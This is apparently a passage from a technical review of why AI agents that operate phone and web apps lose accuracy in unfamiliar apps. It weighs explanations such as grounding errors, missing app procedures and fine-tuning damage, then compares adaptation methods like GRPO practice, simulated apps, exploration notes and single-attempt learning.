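An agent may correctly choose to save a contact and still tap the wrong element, because the apps it was trained on had a button marked "Save" and the new app has a tick in the corner. If this were the main problem, agents in new apps would mostly choose the right kind of action but apply it to the wrong element, and a better grounding model would remove most of the loss.

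Finding controls is a common difficulty. Error rates published by Li and colleagues imply that, on steps where the annotator clicked, their fully trained agent clicked the wrong element 21% of the time and chose another kind of action 12% of the time when given high-level instructions. With low-level instructions, which describe each step, the figures were 13% and 7%. These rates pool familiar and unfamiliar apps, so they can't show that grounding gets worse in new ones. They also leave out some of the hardest cases, because the researchers discarded clicks on anything missing from the accessibility tree.

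The most direct support for the grounding explanation is that GPT-4V's drop in accuracy on new websites disappeared when people did the grounding for it, matching each action it described to an element on the page. The test covered only 30 tasks per set.

Tran and colleagues' tests of hybrid agents in AnyAppBench are evidence against this explanation. Averaged over inherited and new templates, adding a separate grounding model reduced the drop in new apps from about 25 points to 20 for Gemini-3.1-Pro but left it at 19 for GPT-5.1. If locating controls were the main obstacle, a specialised model should have helped more, unless the new layouts reduced its accuracy just as much.

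Human labelers attributed more failures to grounding than to planning, but this doesn't establish that grounding explains more of the loss of accuracy. Either label would be reasonable when an agent looks for "Favourite" in the wrong menu, and Tran and colleagues don't report the human labels separately for original and new apps.

### Not knowing the app's procedure

Apps differ in the steps a task requires as well as in their appearance. One contacts app may have a star on each contact's page, while another puts the same option in a menu that appears only after the contact is saved. An agent that doesn't know an app's steps may recognise every control on the screen and still press the wrong one or stop too early. It should do much better when told the next step.

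The AndroidControl results fit this prediction. Low-level instructions cut the gap in unseen apps by more than half. They also nearly removed the difference between Google's own apps and those of other developers:

| Instructions | Google's apps | Other developers' apps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level | 82.5% | 58.7% | 23.8 |
| Low-level | 86.8% | 85.0% | 1.8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that agents do better in Google's apps because their screen elements are better labeled, and that labels matter most when a task requires more reasoning. But the labels were the same for high-level and low-level instructions. If poor labels mainly made controls hard to find, agents should also have done better in Google's apps with low-level instructions. The sample of Google's apps is small, so those scores could be off by several points.

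Individual actions follow the same pattern. With high-level instructions, the agent recognised 65% of the steps that required going back and 71% of those that required scrolling, compared with 94% and 90% with low-level instructions. Users rarely mention such steps, so the agent has to know how the task proceeds in the app.

It is less clear why the agent often fails to recognise that a task is finished. It recognised the end of an episode 39% of the time with high-level instructions and 68% with low-level ones. The low-level instruction for this step was the word "terminate", and the agent still missed it about a third of the time, so unfamiliarity with the app cannot be the only problem.

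Part of the gap on high-level instructions could instead come from the annotators' habits, which an agent can learn in familiar apps but has to guess in unfamiliar ones. Low-level instructions remove this guesswork. But habits can't explain the drop in accuracy on AnyAppBench, which accepts any route to the goal.

### Memorised cues

A model can also learn a shortcut that works only in its training apps. In *AppBuddy* (Shvo, Hu and colleagues, 2021), a small neural network learned through reinforcement learning to set an alarm in an open-source clock app, a task of at least three steps. At each step, the network received a list of up to 20 screen elements, with each element's text, its place in the screen's structure, and whether it accepted taps or typing. It then output an element's number and a piece of text, which was used only if the element was a text field.

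The trained agent failed to set an alarm in Android's own clock app. Shvo and colleagues think it had memorised which element number to choose on each screen without learning what the elements were for. They therefore shuffled the list of elements during training so that the agent could not rely on the numbers.

The agent trained on shuffled lists failed too. In Android's clock, the plus button had the accessibility label "Add alarm", but the same button in the training app had no label, so the agent couldn't have learned to connect those words with the button. It succeeded in Android's clock only after the researchers both shuffled the list and added similar labels to the training app.

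Memorised positions were therefore only part of the problem. Shvo and colleagues report no run that added labels without shuffling, so the effect of the labels alone is unknown. They also wrote the labels to resemble those in the test app, which made transfer easier than it would be to an app nobody had inspected.

Current agents train on far more than one app, so memorising a single layout would help them little, but they could still learn a similar shortcut. For example, Li and colleagues' agent outputs the coordinates of an element's centre, so it could learn that tapping near the bottom right usually adds something. Their LoRA results fit this explanation, since a higher rank on the full training set raised accuracy in familiar apps but not in unfamiliar ones.

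In *GUI-AC*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also suspect that models rely on outdated habits. They sort a model's attempts to find a control by how successful each attempt was and how much probability the model assigned to it. They regard confident wrong predictions as the most harmful group after a change of platform, and attribute them to layouts learned in earlier training. The sorting alone can't establish that cause, because a model can also be confidently wrong about a screen that resembles nothing in its training.

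Memorised cues explain high scores in familiar apps better than they explain failures in unfamiliar ones. An agent that relied only on such cues would fail in a new app, as the first AppBuddy agent did, but PaLM 2S still got 58.5% of steps right in AndroidControl's unseen apps.

### Damage from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning might also damage general knowledge the model already had. This idea comes from image classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained model. Full fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. Linear probing freezes the network's features, which are the internal quantities it computes from an image, and trains only a new last layer. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85% against 83% on average)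 but less accurate on unfamiliar data (59% against 66%).

This can happen in a model with only two inputs. Suppose the right answer is always 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. Pretraining has produced the feature *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, with *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, and the model's answer is *v* times this feature. In every training example, *x*₂ is 0.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and finds *v* = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning changes *v* and *b*₁ together but leaves *b*₂ unchanged, because *b*₂ has no effect on the training examples. If training starts from *v* = 0 and takes very small steps, *v*² − *b*₁² keeps its initial value of −1. Training ends when *vb*₁ = 2, which gives *v* ≈ 1.25 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.60. The model then fits the training data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

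Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data because the pretrained features change while the last layer is still being learned. When Kumar and colleagues trained the last layer first and then fine-tuned everything, the features changed 10 to 100 times less, and accuracy on unfamiliar data was 10 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. However, full fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar data than training only the last layer (linear probing) when the pretrained features were weaker or the new data closely resembled the old.

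Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, studied when during fine-tuning the loss occurs. Across many image models, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data fairly well. They call any accuracy above that prediction "effective robustness". Models pretrained on large datasets had some of it partway through fine-tuning but had lost it by the end.

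Later studies of image models disagree about how general the damage is. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods and found the opposite ranking, with full fine-tuning the most robust on new kinds of image (73%) and linear probing the least (61%). But Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* that pretraining on a very large dataset doesn't always keep a model robust after fine-tuning.

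Another reason to doubt that Kumar and colleagues' mechanism carries over to GUI agents is that the mechanism depends on a new last layer that starts from random or zero values. A language model that writes its actions as text already has a working last layer, and a LoRA add-on normally has no effect at the start of training. By the reasoning in the two-input example, training should distort such a model much less.

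Grounding experiments from 2026 provide a more direct test. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual GUI Agents*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on phone screens alone and then tested it on phones, desktops and websites. The table gives accuracy on phones and websites, with Lin and colleagues' result for their own method in the last row:

| Training on phone screens | Phone, text | Phone, icons | Web, text | Web, icons |
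|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 72.9% | 80.9% | 64.1% |
| Supervised (SeeClick) | 52.7% | 59.8% | 20.4% | 25.7% |
| Supervised (GUI-Actor) | 74.4% | 76.4% | 32.2% | 63.1% |
| Reinforcement (SE-GUI variant) | 91.5% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 55.1% |
| Reinforcement (GUI-G²) | 91.9% | 77.2% | 72.6% | 51.2% |
| Reinforcement (GUI-AC) | 94.1% | 81.2% | 82.2% | 70.0% |

The two supervised methods, which train on correct answers, had the largest losses on websites. But they also did worse on text controls on phones, the platform they had trained on. Feature distortion should produce a gain on familiar material and a loss elsewhere, so it is probably not the only cause.

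GUI-Actor's recovery is also evidence against lasting damage. Its accuracy on web text rose from 32.2% back to 74.4% after further training on desktop screens, before the web stage of training. Desktop screens may resemble websites, but knowledge destroyed by training would be unlikely to return so easily.

The SE-GUI variant and GUI-G² fit the prediction better, gaining 1 to 4 points on phones and losing 7 to 13 on websites. GUI-AC improved on both, so training on phones doesn't have to make a model worse on websites. Similarly, in Lu and colleagues' grounding test, training on old Android versions raised accuracy on websites.

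Liu and colleagues also removed the penalty that keeps their own model close to its starting version. Without it, the model trained on phones was less accurate on text controls, by 10.3 points on websites and 9.4 points on phones. The penalty evidently helps, but the similar size of the two drops is little evidence that it specifically protects knowledge of unfamiliar screens.

Li and colleagues cite Kumar and Andreassen to explain why they also tested models without fine-tuning. In their results, however, fine-tuning improved accuracy in unfamiliar apps, though a method that changes the model less might have improved it more.

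### Too few apps

If an agent needs to learn how apps behave in general, a thousand episodes from one app may teach it little more than the first few. A simple statistical model shows why. Suppose the agent estimates some regularity, such as where apps put the option to delete an item, by averaging over *a* apps with *m* episodes each. The variance of its estimate is

σ²/*a* + τ²/(*am*),

where σ² is the variation between apps and τ² is the variation between episodes within an app. More episodes per app reduce only the second term.

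AndroidControl's training set has 769 apps and about 18 episodes per app. If episodes within an app vary as much as apps vary from one another, doubling the episodes per app would lower the variance of an average over the training set by less than 3%, while doubling the number of apps would halve it. An agent does more than take averages, but this calculation shows how additional episodes from the same apps can stop helping in new apps while still improving accuracy in familiar ones.

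The evidence that a shortage of apps in the training data causes the loss of accuracy is so far indirect. Accuracy on AndroidControl's unseen splits rose more slowly as the training set grew. A shortage of apps would produce this slowdown, because as a random sample grows, a larger share of the added episodes comes from apps already included. Other kinds of diminishing returns could also produce it. In image models, Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness increased with the diversity of the data, but also with its size and difficulty.

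Training on a few apps may be enough for grounding alone. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Aria-UI on only 18 apps and improved its accuracy in dozens of others. A shortage of training apps is therefore a more plausible explanation for agents not knowing procedures than for grounding errors, because procedures vary more from app to app than the look of a button does.

The number of training apps also can't explain why the gap was larger at the higher LoRA rank, since the apps were the same at both ranks.

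### Why step instructions help more than sub-goals

The results from AndroidControl and AnyAppBench seem to conflict. Low-level instructions narrowed the accuracy gap in AndroidControl, but sub-goals, which also break the task into smaller parts, did not close the gap in AnyAppBench.

AndroidControl's annotators could see the app when they wrote their instructions. Some of these instructions name the control, as in "click the search bar". Others, such as "add a new alarm", give only the next step, but they still follow the app's order of steps, and the agent receives each one on the right screen. Gemini wrote the sub-goals without seeing any app, so they couldn't include where to find an option in a particular app.

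A lack of knowledge about the particular app therefore explains both results better than a lack of general planning ability. If planning were the main problem in new apps, the sub-goals should have helped most there, but in the five categories where they helped overall, they helped more in the original apps. The sub-goals probably closed less than a third of the original 14.9-point gap, since the 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from a narrowing of 4.4 points to a widening of 13.1.

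The human failure labels suggest that the effect of sub-goals varied between categories because the types of failure differed. Annotators attributed 101 failures to planning and 65 to grounding in the categories where sub-goals helped, compared with 50 and 129 in those where sub-goals hurt. Different annotators labelled different categories, though, so the contrast may partly reflect differences in how they labelled failures.

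The two experiments also differ in ways unrelated to app knowledge. PaLM 2S had been trained on low-level instructions, while the AnyAppBench agents may have had no practice with lists of sub-goals. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the AnyAppBench agents, scored 10.7 points lower with the list in the categories where sub-goals hurt performance, so the extra text may have distracted it. Low-level instructions also arrive one at a time, so the agent does not have to track its progress.

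Some earlier results count against this explanation. GraceBench's detailed instructions contain a working route through the app, and *GUI vs. CLI* added menu paths for the program in use, but neither raised success by as much as a point. These tests didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar software, so the agents may have already known the routes.

The explanation that agents lose accuracy because they don't know the app would be wrong if giving them correct directions for apps they demonstrably didn't know failed to narrow the gap. It would also be wrong if general sub-goals, written without seeing the app but shown one at a time on the right screen, narrowed the AndroidControl gap as much as the annotators' instructions do. That second result would mean that the agents' difficulty is keeping track of the task.

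### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To test whether agents lose accuracy because they train on too few apps, researchers could vary the number of apps while keeping the number of episodes fixed. Two training sets could each have 2,000 episodes, one with 20 from each of 100 apps and the other with four from each of 500. Both should have the same mix of app categories and actions. A third set, with four episodes from each of the 100 apps, would show how much the extra episodes per app help. If having too few apps explains the loss, the 500-app agent should do clearly better in unseen apps, and going from four to 20 episodes per app should add little. Each agent would need several training runs, because the differences may be only a few points.

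A live test could compare three kinds of help in both familiar and unfamiliar apps. The table gives the expected effect on the gap if only one thing were missing:

| Help given to the agent | If it can't find controls | If it lacks the app's procedure | If it lacks general planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals written without seeing the app | Little change | Little change | Gap closes |
| Written directions for this app | Little change | Gap closes | Gap closes |
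| A person locates each control the agent describes | Gap closes | Little change | Little change |

The written directions should describe the route without giving positions on the screen, or they would help with grounding as well.

To test whether an agent relies on memorised cues, a tester could move the buttons and reorder the menus in an app from the training set, while keeping the labels and steps the same. An agent that had learned what the controls mean should lose little accuracy. The tester should also try both layouts with the same model without fine-tuning, in case the new layout is harder to use.

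A researcher could check whether fine-tuning damages a model by testing it on the same steps in unseen apps before and after fine-tuning, then counting the steps that only the earlier version gets right. The starting model has to be reasonably capable. PaLM 2S got only 19.5% of high-level steps right before fine-tuning, so there were few correct steps to lose. If the fine-tuned model gets the lost steps right again after brief training on a different set of apps, the knowledge was still in the model.

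## Training and adaptation methods for unseen apps

If agents fail in unfamiliar apps mainly because they don't know how those apps work, practice in the new app should help more than extra practice in other apps. Researchers have tried both, and most use reinforcement learning instead of collecting more human demonstrations. AndroidControl's trend implied that tens of millions of demonstrations would be needed. The results so far favour practice in the new app, but the tests are small, and an app is no longer unseen once the agent has practised in it.

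### Learning from groups of attempts

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task, so the agent learns from how the successful ones differed from the rest.

Suppose an agent tries eight times to set an alarm for Saturdays and succeeds twice. Each success earns a reward *R* of 1, and each failure earns 0. GRPO gives attempt *i* the advantage

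*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the eight rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Here μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Every action in an attempt receives the advantage of the whole attempt. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

This is a crude way to judge a single attempt, because an agent that set the right time but forgot to choose Saturday gets a negative advantage even for its correct taps. Over the whole group, these errors largely cancel out. The eight advantages add up to zero, so an action that occurs once in every attempt, such as tapping "Add alarm", is neither encouraged nor discouraged overall. If only the two successful attempts include a tap on "Saturday", that tap is clearly encouraged.

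GRPO also limits how far one group can change the model. Let *r* be an action's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt. Training maximises the average of

min(*r* · *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*),

where "clip" keeps *r* between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, an action that started with a probability of 30% earns nothing extra for rising above 36%. Many versions add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

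An agent may succeed too rarely in an unfamiliar app to learn from its attempts. When every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group's mean, so the agent learns nothing from that group. In groups of eight, this happens 17% of the time if each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and 66% of the time if each has a 5% chance.

### AndroidWorld-Generalization

Gu and colleagues trained agents with GRPO to measure how well learning in some apps transfers to others. Their benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, splits AndroidWorld's tasks into training and test sets in three ways, so that the test set contains new task instances, new task templates or new apps. They balanced the average difficulty of the training and test tasks in each split.

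The researchers started from the 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS. At each training step, the agent made eight attempts at each of two tasks. For the comparison in the table, it trained for 500 steps, or 8,000 attempts. They repeated the experiment with PPO, an older method that estimates the value of individual steps within an attempt instead of comparing whole attempts.

| What is new in the test | Training instances / templates / apps | Test instances / templates / apps | Gain with GRPO | Gain with PPO |
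|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 1,149 / 78 / 17 | 234 / 78 / 17 | 21.8 points | 17.1 points |
| Templates | 836 / 57 / 14 | 54 / 18 / 14 | 15.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Apps and templates | 905 / 62 / 12 | 48 / 16 / 5 | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |

The paper's summary reports a 26.1% gain on unseen instances, meaning 26.1 percentage points. The agent's success rate rose from 23.0% to 49.1% over 2,000 training steps, with easy tasks first. This gain isn't comparable with the 15.7 points for templates and 8.3 points for apps, which come from 500 steps.

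Gu and colleagues also used a different test for the longer run, scoring it on all 116 AndroidWorld templates, although only 78 were in the training set. The other 38 produce the same task whatever the random seed, so the researchers couldn't make separate training and test instances from them. The agent therefore never trained on about a third of the templates in that test.

The 8.3-point gain on unseen apps equals four of 48 instances. Gu and colleagues show the starting score only in a plot, but *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the score after training as 27.1%, or 13 instances. The agent must therefore have completed about nine instances, or 18.8%, before training.

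A net gain of four instances is weak evidence by itself. Even if those four were the only ones whose outcome changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Half of the test instances also come from a single recipe app, so they are not independent. The PPO run produced the same net gain, which makes luck a less likely explanation, though it was tested on the same few tasks.

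The gain on unseen templates corresponds to about eight instances. The figure of 15.7% matches eight out of 51 but no whole number out of 54, so the score may leave out one template. The agent could complete five of the unseen templates only after training. One was recipe deletion, which it learned from a related food search, and Gu and colleagues traced the other four to similar training templates as well.

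In the template and app experiments, the agent kept improving on its training tasks after its success on the test tasks had levelled off. With only 12 training apps, it had little chance to learn what apps have in common, so the small gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning in hundreds of apps could achieve.

### Simulated apps

Adding more apps takes a lot of memory and time with ordinary phone emulators. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that each AndroidWorld emulator uses about 4.5 GB of memory and takes 78 seconds to start. Everyday apps cause further problems because researchers can't read a shopping app's internal records, reset an account to an earlier state or take back a payment.

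MobileGym replaces real apps with 28 imitations that run in a web browser, 12 modelled on everyday apps and 16 on system apps. A structured text file holds the complete state of the simulated phone, so a program can check the outcome, restore the starting state or copy it for a group of GRPO attempts. Each simulated phone uses about 400 MB of memory and starts in three seconds. Wu and colleagues ran 256 of them on one server. They mention similar environments for websites, including WebGym, which offers realistic training tasks.

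Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with GRPO in MobileGym for only ten steps, or 960 attempts. Its success rate on 256 test templates rose from 9.4% to 22.2%. On moderately difficult tasks it rose from 12.3% to 37.7%, but on the hardest ones only from 0.3% to 1.2%. GRPO should produce little improvement on tasks where the starting model almost never succeeds.

The training and test templates differ, but Wu and colleagues don't say that they split them by app. The 12.8-point gain therefore shows transfer to new tasks and can't be compared with Gu and colleagues' 8.3 points for new apps.

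They also tested the model on a real phone, where the trained version completed 43 of 59 tasks and the original completed 19. This gain of 40.7 percentage points was 95% as large as the 42.8-point gain on the same tasks in simulation. But they had chosen these tasks from the 67 on which at least one version of the model showed some success in simulation. Both versions failed all 15 tasks they sampled from the other 189. If training would not improve success on any of those 189 tasks on a real phone, the gain over the full test set would be about 11 points.

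The real apps differed from the imitations in layout details, content and behaviour. In one task, the agent had to post in a Reddit community that requires a label on each post. The original model kept tapping the disabled Post button until it ran out of steps, while the trained model detected the missing label and completed the task. The phone test is good evidence that skills learned in an imitation carry over to the real app. It is weaker evidence about performance on apps that have no imitation in the training environment.

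### Exploring an app before using it

People often explore a new app before they need it. In *GUI-Xplore*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a recording of this kind of exploration. Their dataset has exploration videos of 312 apps, averaging roughly 22 minutes each. An automatic tool explored 207 of the apps, and paid workers explored the other 105.

Their agent, Xplore-Agent, turns the video into a map in four stages:

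1. It finds the frames just before and after each action by looking for sudden changes in brightness.
2. A fine-tuned model describes each screen's elements and the action that led to the next screen.
3. GPT groups screens that have the same function, such as all the pages that show a single product.
4. The groups become points on a map, the actions become links between them, and GPT consults this map when it answers a question about the app.

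The map takes about 45,000 tokens per app, compared with more than five million for the screen descriptions without grouping.

Sun and colleagues tested the agent on 500 actions in 20 apps whose videos were not part of its training. It got 30.4% of steps right, compared with 15.8% for CogAgent, the best earlier agent. The videos didn't contain the action sequences in the test, so the agent couldn't copy them.

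The 14.6-point difference can't be attributed to exploration alone. Besides receiving no video, CogAgent used a different model and different training. Running Xplore-Agent on the same actions without its map would separate these effects, but Sun and colleagues report no such test. The agent answered in text about recorded screens, so the result measures step accuracy, not success in a live app.

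Notes from exploring an app can also be wrong or out of date. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* compared 176 tasks across app versions and found that only 44% kept the same sequence of steps after an update. Its method, SAGE, therefore teaches an agent to judge its notes before using them.

SAGE explores an app automatically. A model sorts the parts of each screen into navigation, functions, repeated content and distractions such as advertisements. The explorer taps mostly on navigation and functions, and never on distractions. It merges equivalent screens, records which action leads where, and uses a model to write a task for each useful path. In tests on 20 apps, it found about 148 different screens in 600 steps, while the best earlier explorer needed about 1,500 steps to find 101.

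The researchers create training examples by damaging these paths: deleting steps, inserting irrelevant ones, replacing the ending or swapping in a path meant for another goal. The agent must state whether it will follow the notes, use part of them or ignore them, and then choose an action.

After this training, correct notes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on recorded steps by 20.4 points, compared with 13.1 points after ordinary fine-tuning. Notes for the wrong goal raised accuracy by 6.1 points after this training but lowered it by 1.6 points after ordinary fine-tuning. A wrong-goal path comes from the same app, so it may still contain useful information, such as how to reach the right menu.

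Results in live apps were less encouraging. The table shows how much each model's success on 144 tasks changed when it was given notes, averaged over correct and damaged notes.

| Model | Training | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Ordinary | −6.8 | −10.3 | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | SAGE | −2.6 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | Ordinary | −7.7 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
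| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | SAGE | −1.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

On AndroidWorld, both models did worse with notes than without them, even after SAGE training. The averages include deliberately damaged notes, so results with accurate notes may have been better. But even the accurate notes came from explorations where the app started in a different state and had different content than in the tasks.

This counts against the view that agents mainly lack knowledge of the app, since good notes should then help a lot. It doesn't refute that view, because the test didn't single out apps that were new to the models, and small models may be poor at following written directions.

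### Practising in the new app

An agent can also practise in the new app before the test. Gu and colleagues took the agent that had trained in 12 apps and gave it eight practice tasks in each of the five unseen apps. The practice tasks used the same templates as the test tasks, but with different values. Training a separate copy of the model for each app raised success by 10.4 points, from 27.1% to 37.5%. A single copy trained on all five apps gained 6.3 points.

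The agent completed 13 of 48 tasks before this training, 18 with a separate copy trained for each app, and 16 with one copy shared across five apps. Gu and colleagues credit the difference between separate and shared copies to personalisation. But each separate copy apparently had 50 training steps in its app, while the shared copy split 50 steps among all five. The extra practice could explain a difference of two tasks.

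The 27.1% score is zero-shot. The agent then practised the same templates in the same apps before scoring 37.5%, so the second score is not zero-shot and is more like an ordinary in-domain result.

This kind of practice requires a resettable copy of the app, practice tasks and a program that checks the outcome. A user could hardly provide any of these for a banking app. At the usual 16 attempts per training step, 50 steps take 800 attempts per app.

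Replacing the checking program with an AI judge makes practice easier to arrange but less effective. In a separate experiment on easy tasks, Gu and colleagues trained one agent with rewards from AndroidWorld's checkers and another with rewards from Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 400 steps, the first agent had gained 26.2 points and the second 11.5. Gemini often marked failed attempts as successful, and its success estimates became more inflated as training went on. Wu and colleagues manually reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on phone runs and found errors in 12 of 118 cases.

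### Practice with written notes

CoAdapt-GUI adds written notes to this kind of practice. Each note covers when it applies, what to do, what can go wrong and how to check the result. For example, one note on calendar entries has the agent set the end time separately instead of assuming it follows the start time, then reopen the saved entry to check it.

The system starts with notes from other apps in the same Google Play category. A filter removes app names, internal identifiers and other details that belong to one app. If no training app shares the new app's category, the agent starts with no notes. It then repeats the following steps for up to 20 rounds:

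1. It picks a practice task and one or two versions of the notes.
2. It makes four attempts at the task with each version.
3. A checking program scores the attempts, and the system updates its rating of each version.
4. Claude Opus 4.7 compares the successes with the failures and proposes a revised version for later rounds.
5. When the attempts have different outcomes, the same data update a LoRA add-on, using a comparison within each group as in GRPO.

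The last step compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task that used the same notes. Otherwise an attempt could look better than average merely because it had better notes, and training would reinforce its actions as if they were the reason.

Guo and colleagues ran two tests. One used the practice tasks and 48 test instances from AndroidWorld-Generalization, where the test tasks differ from the practice tasks only in their values. The other, AndroidWorld Plus, also tests agents on task templates they did not practice. It has 12 training apps and 13 new ones, with 60 templates for practice in the new apps and 35 for the test. The 105 test episodes cover 12 of the new apps.

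| Method | New values (48) | New templates, all (105) | Category seen in training (54) | New category (51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.1% | 38.6% | 47.2% | 29.4% |
| Notes from other apps only | 28.8% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| Practice changes the model | 37.5% | 40.0% | 53.7% | 25.5% |
| Practice changes the notes | 35.0% | 48.1% | 63.9% | 31.4% |
| Practice changes both | 45.0% | 52.9% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

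On tasks with new values, practice that changed both the notes and the model raised success to 45.0%, or 21.6 of 48 tasks. The comparison with 37.5% is less reliable because Guo and colleagues copied that score from Gu and colleagues instead of running the method themselves. In their own runs, changing both scored 10 points higher than changing the notes alone. The standard deviation over five runs was below two points, but all five used the same 48 tasks.

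Changing only the model gained 10.4 points on new values but only 1.4 on new templates. The agent may have learned the practised tasks more than the app. The two tests also used different models and amounts of practice, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Notes did better on new templates, perhaps because a rule such as "reopen the entry and check it" applies to many tasks.

Most of the gain on new templates came from apps in familiar categories, where practice that changed both raised success by 23 points, or about 12 tasks. In new categories, it raised success by 4.9 points, or two to three of 51 tasks, which could easily be chance. Practice that changed only the model reduced the number of successful tasks by two.

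Some of the new templates closely resemble the ones the agent practised. In the Settings app, the agent practised turning Bluetooth on and off, and all six test templates involved the Wi-Fi switch. These six make up a third of the episodes in familiar categories.

Notes may also help by producing the first success that GRPO needs. During practice in Chrome, every attempt failed for 11 rounds, so the model had nothing to learn from. In round 12, one of four attempts with revised notes succeeded at a maze task, while every attempt with the original notes failed. The revised notes included an instruction to change approach when repeated actions had no effect.

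### Learning from one attempt at each task

A deployed agent usually can't practise, because its actions have real consequences. In *One Rollout Is All You Get*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore allow only one attempt at each task, with no checking program or practice period. Their method, SOLO, updates the agent between user requests.

After each attempt, GPT-5-mini judges from the screens and actions whether the agent completed the task. If it judges the attempt a failure, it looks for a smaller task that the agent did complete. For example, if the agent had to create a contact for Jack White and mark it as a favourite, but only saved the contact, SOLO could keep the first part of that attempt under the instruction "create a contact for Jack White". A separate check of the resulting screen must confirm that the agent completed the smaller task.

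SOLO keeps the four most recent accepted attempts. After each new one, it makes a small update to a LoRA add-on if at least one of the four was a complete success. At each point in the agent's output, the update shifts a little probability to the model's four most likely next tokens from all the others, keeping the four in the same order, rather than training the agent to copy its actions exactly. If the four had probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the targets would be about 63%, 21%, 11% and 5%. Such an update is more likely to make an agent steadier at what it already tends to do than to teach it a procedure it would never try.

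Wang and colleagues tested SOLO on three sequences of tasks, each of which the agent went through three times:

| Task sequence | Attempts | UI-TARS-7B, unchanged | UI-TARS-7B, SOLO | Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged | Qwen3-VL-8B, SOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 324 | 20.8% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 24.9% |
| VisualWebArena | 411 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| MobileWorld | 120 | 6.1% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 13.3% |

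The gains of three to six points are averages over three runs. They appeared with both models on all three sequences, so they are unlikely to be due to chance overall. On the phone tasks in MobileWorld, though, the gains amount to only about four more successes in 120 attempts.

The agents returned to the same sites and apps throughout, and every task came up three times, so this is not a test on held-out apps. Only the first attempt in each app is zero-shot. After that, the score combines the agent's original ability with what it has learned so far. In two of the six comparisons, Wang and colleagues saw a clear gain during the first pass, before any task had been repeated, so SOLO does more than memorise individual tasks.

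Only 66% of the attempts the AI judge accepted on WebArena were real successes, and only 51% on VisualWebArena. SOLO still improved the agents, whereas Gemini's errors reduced the gain of Gu and colleagues' agent by more than half. SOLO's updates change the model much less, which probably limits the harm from a wrong judgment. The errors could still add up over a longer period. With Qwen3-VL-8B, attempts became two to three steps longer by the third pass. Without a checking program, the user would have no simple way to detect a decline.

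### Cost, information and size of test

The table compares what each method needs from the new app. MobileGym is missing because its test doesn't separate apps.

| Method | Needed from the new app | Experience in the new app | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO in 12 other apps | Nothing | None | 48 instances, 5 apps | about 18.8% to 27.1% |
| Further GRPO in each new app | Practice tasks, checking program, resets | About 800 attempts per app | The same 48 instances | 27.1% to 37.5% |
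| CoAdapt-GUI, new values | The same, plus a model to write notes | 8 practice tasks per app | The same 48 instances | 27.1% to 45.0% |
| CoAdapt-GUI, new templates | The same | Up to 160 attempts per app | 105 episodes, 12 apps | 38.6% to 52.9% |
| GUI-Xplore | A recorded tour | About 22 minutes of video | 500 recorded steps, 20 apps | 30.4%, against 15.8% for another agent |
| SAGE | Automatic exploration | Hundreds of steps per app | 144 live tasks | −2.6 to +7.7 points from notes |
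| SOLO | The user's own tasks and an AI judge | One attempt per task | 120 to 411 attempts | +3 to +6 points |

Only the top row's score is zero-shot, because that agent has no information about the new app. GUI-Xplore and SAGE give the model a map or a set of notes with information about the app that a first-time user wouldn't have, though they don't train it on the task being tested.

The methods also use compute at different times. Gu and colleagues' 2,000-step run took about 480 GPU-hours, and the 500-step runs presumably took around a quarter of that. The developer does this training once, however many apps the agent later encounters. CoAdapt-GUI takes 9 to 10 GPU-hours for each new app, so adapting to 50 apps would take about as much compute as the 2,000-step run. A video or an automatic exploration requires less compute, and all users of the same app version could share it.

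Success rose most where the agent could practise repeatedly, with a reset after each attempt and a reliable check of the result. The open-source apps in AndroidWorld allow this, but most apps with accounts, payments or messages to other people do not. An imitation like those in MobileGym could let the agent practise safely, but someone would have to build one for the new app and keep it up to date.
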